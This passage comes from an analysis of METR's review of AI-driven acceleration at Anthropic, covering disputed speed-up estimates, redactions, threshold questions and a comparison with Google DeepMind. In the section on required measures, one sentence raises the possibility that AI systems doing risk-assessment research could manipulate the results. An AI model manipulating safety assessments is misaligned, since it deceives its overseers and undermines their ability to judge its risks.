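According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After the report, he said he had been seriously wrong. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier, as described above.

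But Anthropic had already published much of the evidence. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks before METR's report, gave an estimate of at least 1.5. thezvi argues that people who were surprised in November had made a mistake earlier. That is a little harsh, since a company preparing to sell shares had reasons to exaggerate its progress, and an outside check of its data is better evidence than its own estimate.

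### Objections to the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the index scores could instead reflect a one-time jump, since Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models and such runs usually bring one. Allowing for the jump, Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4. thezvi thinks this explanation was reasonable when people could see only released models, but that the internal models rule it out because they continue the faster trend.

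Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted. This may be true, but readers would then have to set aside an argument they can check and trust one that was redacted.

METR's alternative calculations ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Rodriguez reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or its models might have been less tuned to the benchmarks than theirs. If Anthropic was catching up, part of the acceleration will end once it has caught up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result, but checking it against public data convinced him.

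A new training method can also make a trend steeper without AI doing any research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. That shift doesn't easily explain a change at Anthropic in October 2025, because reasoning models had been available for about a year by then.

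The index also mostly covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate progress on ordinary work. But it could also understate progress. According to Rodriguez, METR points out that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or better algorithms would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks. Developers can't safely plan on the rate falling back, but they shouldn't treat the finding as a forecast that the rate will keep doubling.

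### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed evidence. It warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

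Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

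The roadmap argument is a good reason to withhold methods but a weaker reason to withhold numbers such as the range of METR's more detailed estimates, which would be much less useful to a competitor trying to copy Anthropic. A regulator or a second outside group could also read the full report in confidence, so that someone other than METR could check the conclusion without helping competitors.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. Without that check, outsiders know roughly how fast the models are improving but not how much of Anthropic's compute goes to making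 them safe.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

The dispute is about dramatic acceleration, since nobody in it argues that Anthropic's models can replace its whole research staff. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, up from almost none earlier in the year, but people still supervised it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

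METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Models can cross the threshold while posing low catastrophic risk because Anthropic set it to give early warning. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

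Anthropic had written in August that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". When METR used the company's private figures, it got 1.97, according to Rodriguez. The uncertainty ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so it was impossible to tell from the data which side of the threshold Anthropic was on, and the company chose the interpretation that required less of it.

The 80% estimate complicates the choice of baseline. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would have been 1.2. The new rate is double the historical one but only about 1.7 times what Anthropic could have expected this year without AI. A strict reader of the policy could say that this falls short of the threshold. However, the policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, which suggests that other causes may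 contribute.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in its latest filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The words "or expects" in the policy were meant to cover the second reason, so this is a case in which a forecast helped to trigger a threshold.

McCandlish, who is also the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, had promised on 5 November to publish Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. As of early December, neither that analysis nor any version of the policy later than 3.4 appears to be public. Investors may therefore have learned that Anthropic had crossed the threshold before the public could read the company's reasons.

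### What crossing it requires

On paper, Anthropic was better prepared for this threshold than OpenAI had been for a Critical cyber model. Its policy already listed the measures it would take, and by April the company had launched the security projects among them. But according to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in the filing only that it was evaluating the implications.

Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to take them alone. They include security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, and controls that even the chief executive could not get around. Anthropic also recommends very high standards of evidence, because at this stage AI systems may do much of the research behind a risk assessment and could manipulate the results. This would directly affect foresight, since a developer might be using a model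 to forecast the dangers of its successor.

Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, its two conditional promises to delay can also apply, but both depend on what competitors are doing. Two other delays, the training run it postponed in November and its 14-day wait between models, apply regardless of what competitors do and give staff more time to catch up with the faster pace.

### Google DeepMind's different result

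Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

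A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, seemed to disagree. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The two statements can both be true, because one concerns the rate of progress and the other its causes. Suppose an index used to rise 14 points a year, and harder problems would have cut that to 10. If AI adds four points, the trend stays steady even though AI produced more than a quarter of the gains. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work than the October figures covered, or promoting his company's models.

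The comparison with Anthropic is harder. Both companies use an index of benchmarks, but the indices may contain different tests, and METR's estimate includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Also, if Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, it could show a large speed-up while ending up no faster than Google DeepMind.

The 88% figure is also consistent with METR's findings. At Anthropic, too, AI mostly assists people instead of working alone. An engineer who steers ten agents at once contributes to every change and may still get far more done than before.

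To find out whether AI is speeding up one company more than the other, someone would have to run the same tests on both companies' models, including unreleased models, and compare progress over the same dates. They would also have to estimate how fast each company would have progressed without AI. Until then, Google DeepMind has no good reason to double the rate in its own forecasts just because Anthropic's rate doubled, but it has a reason to check its index more than once a year.
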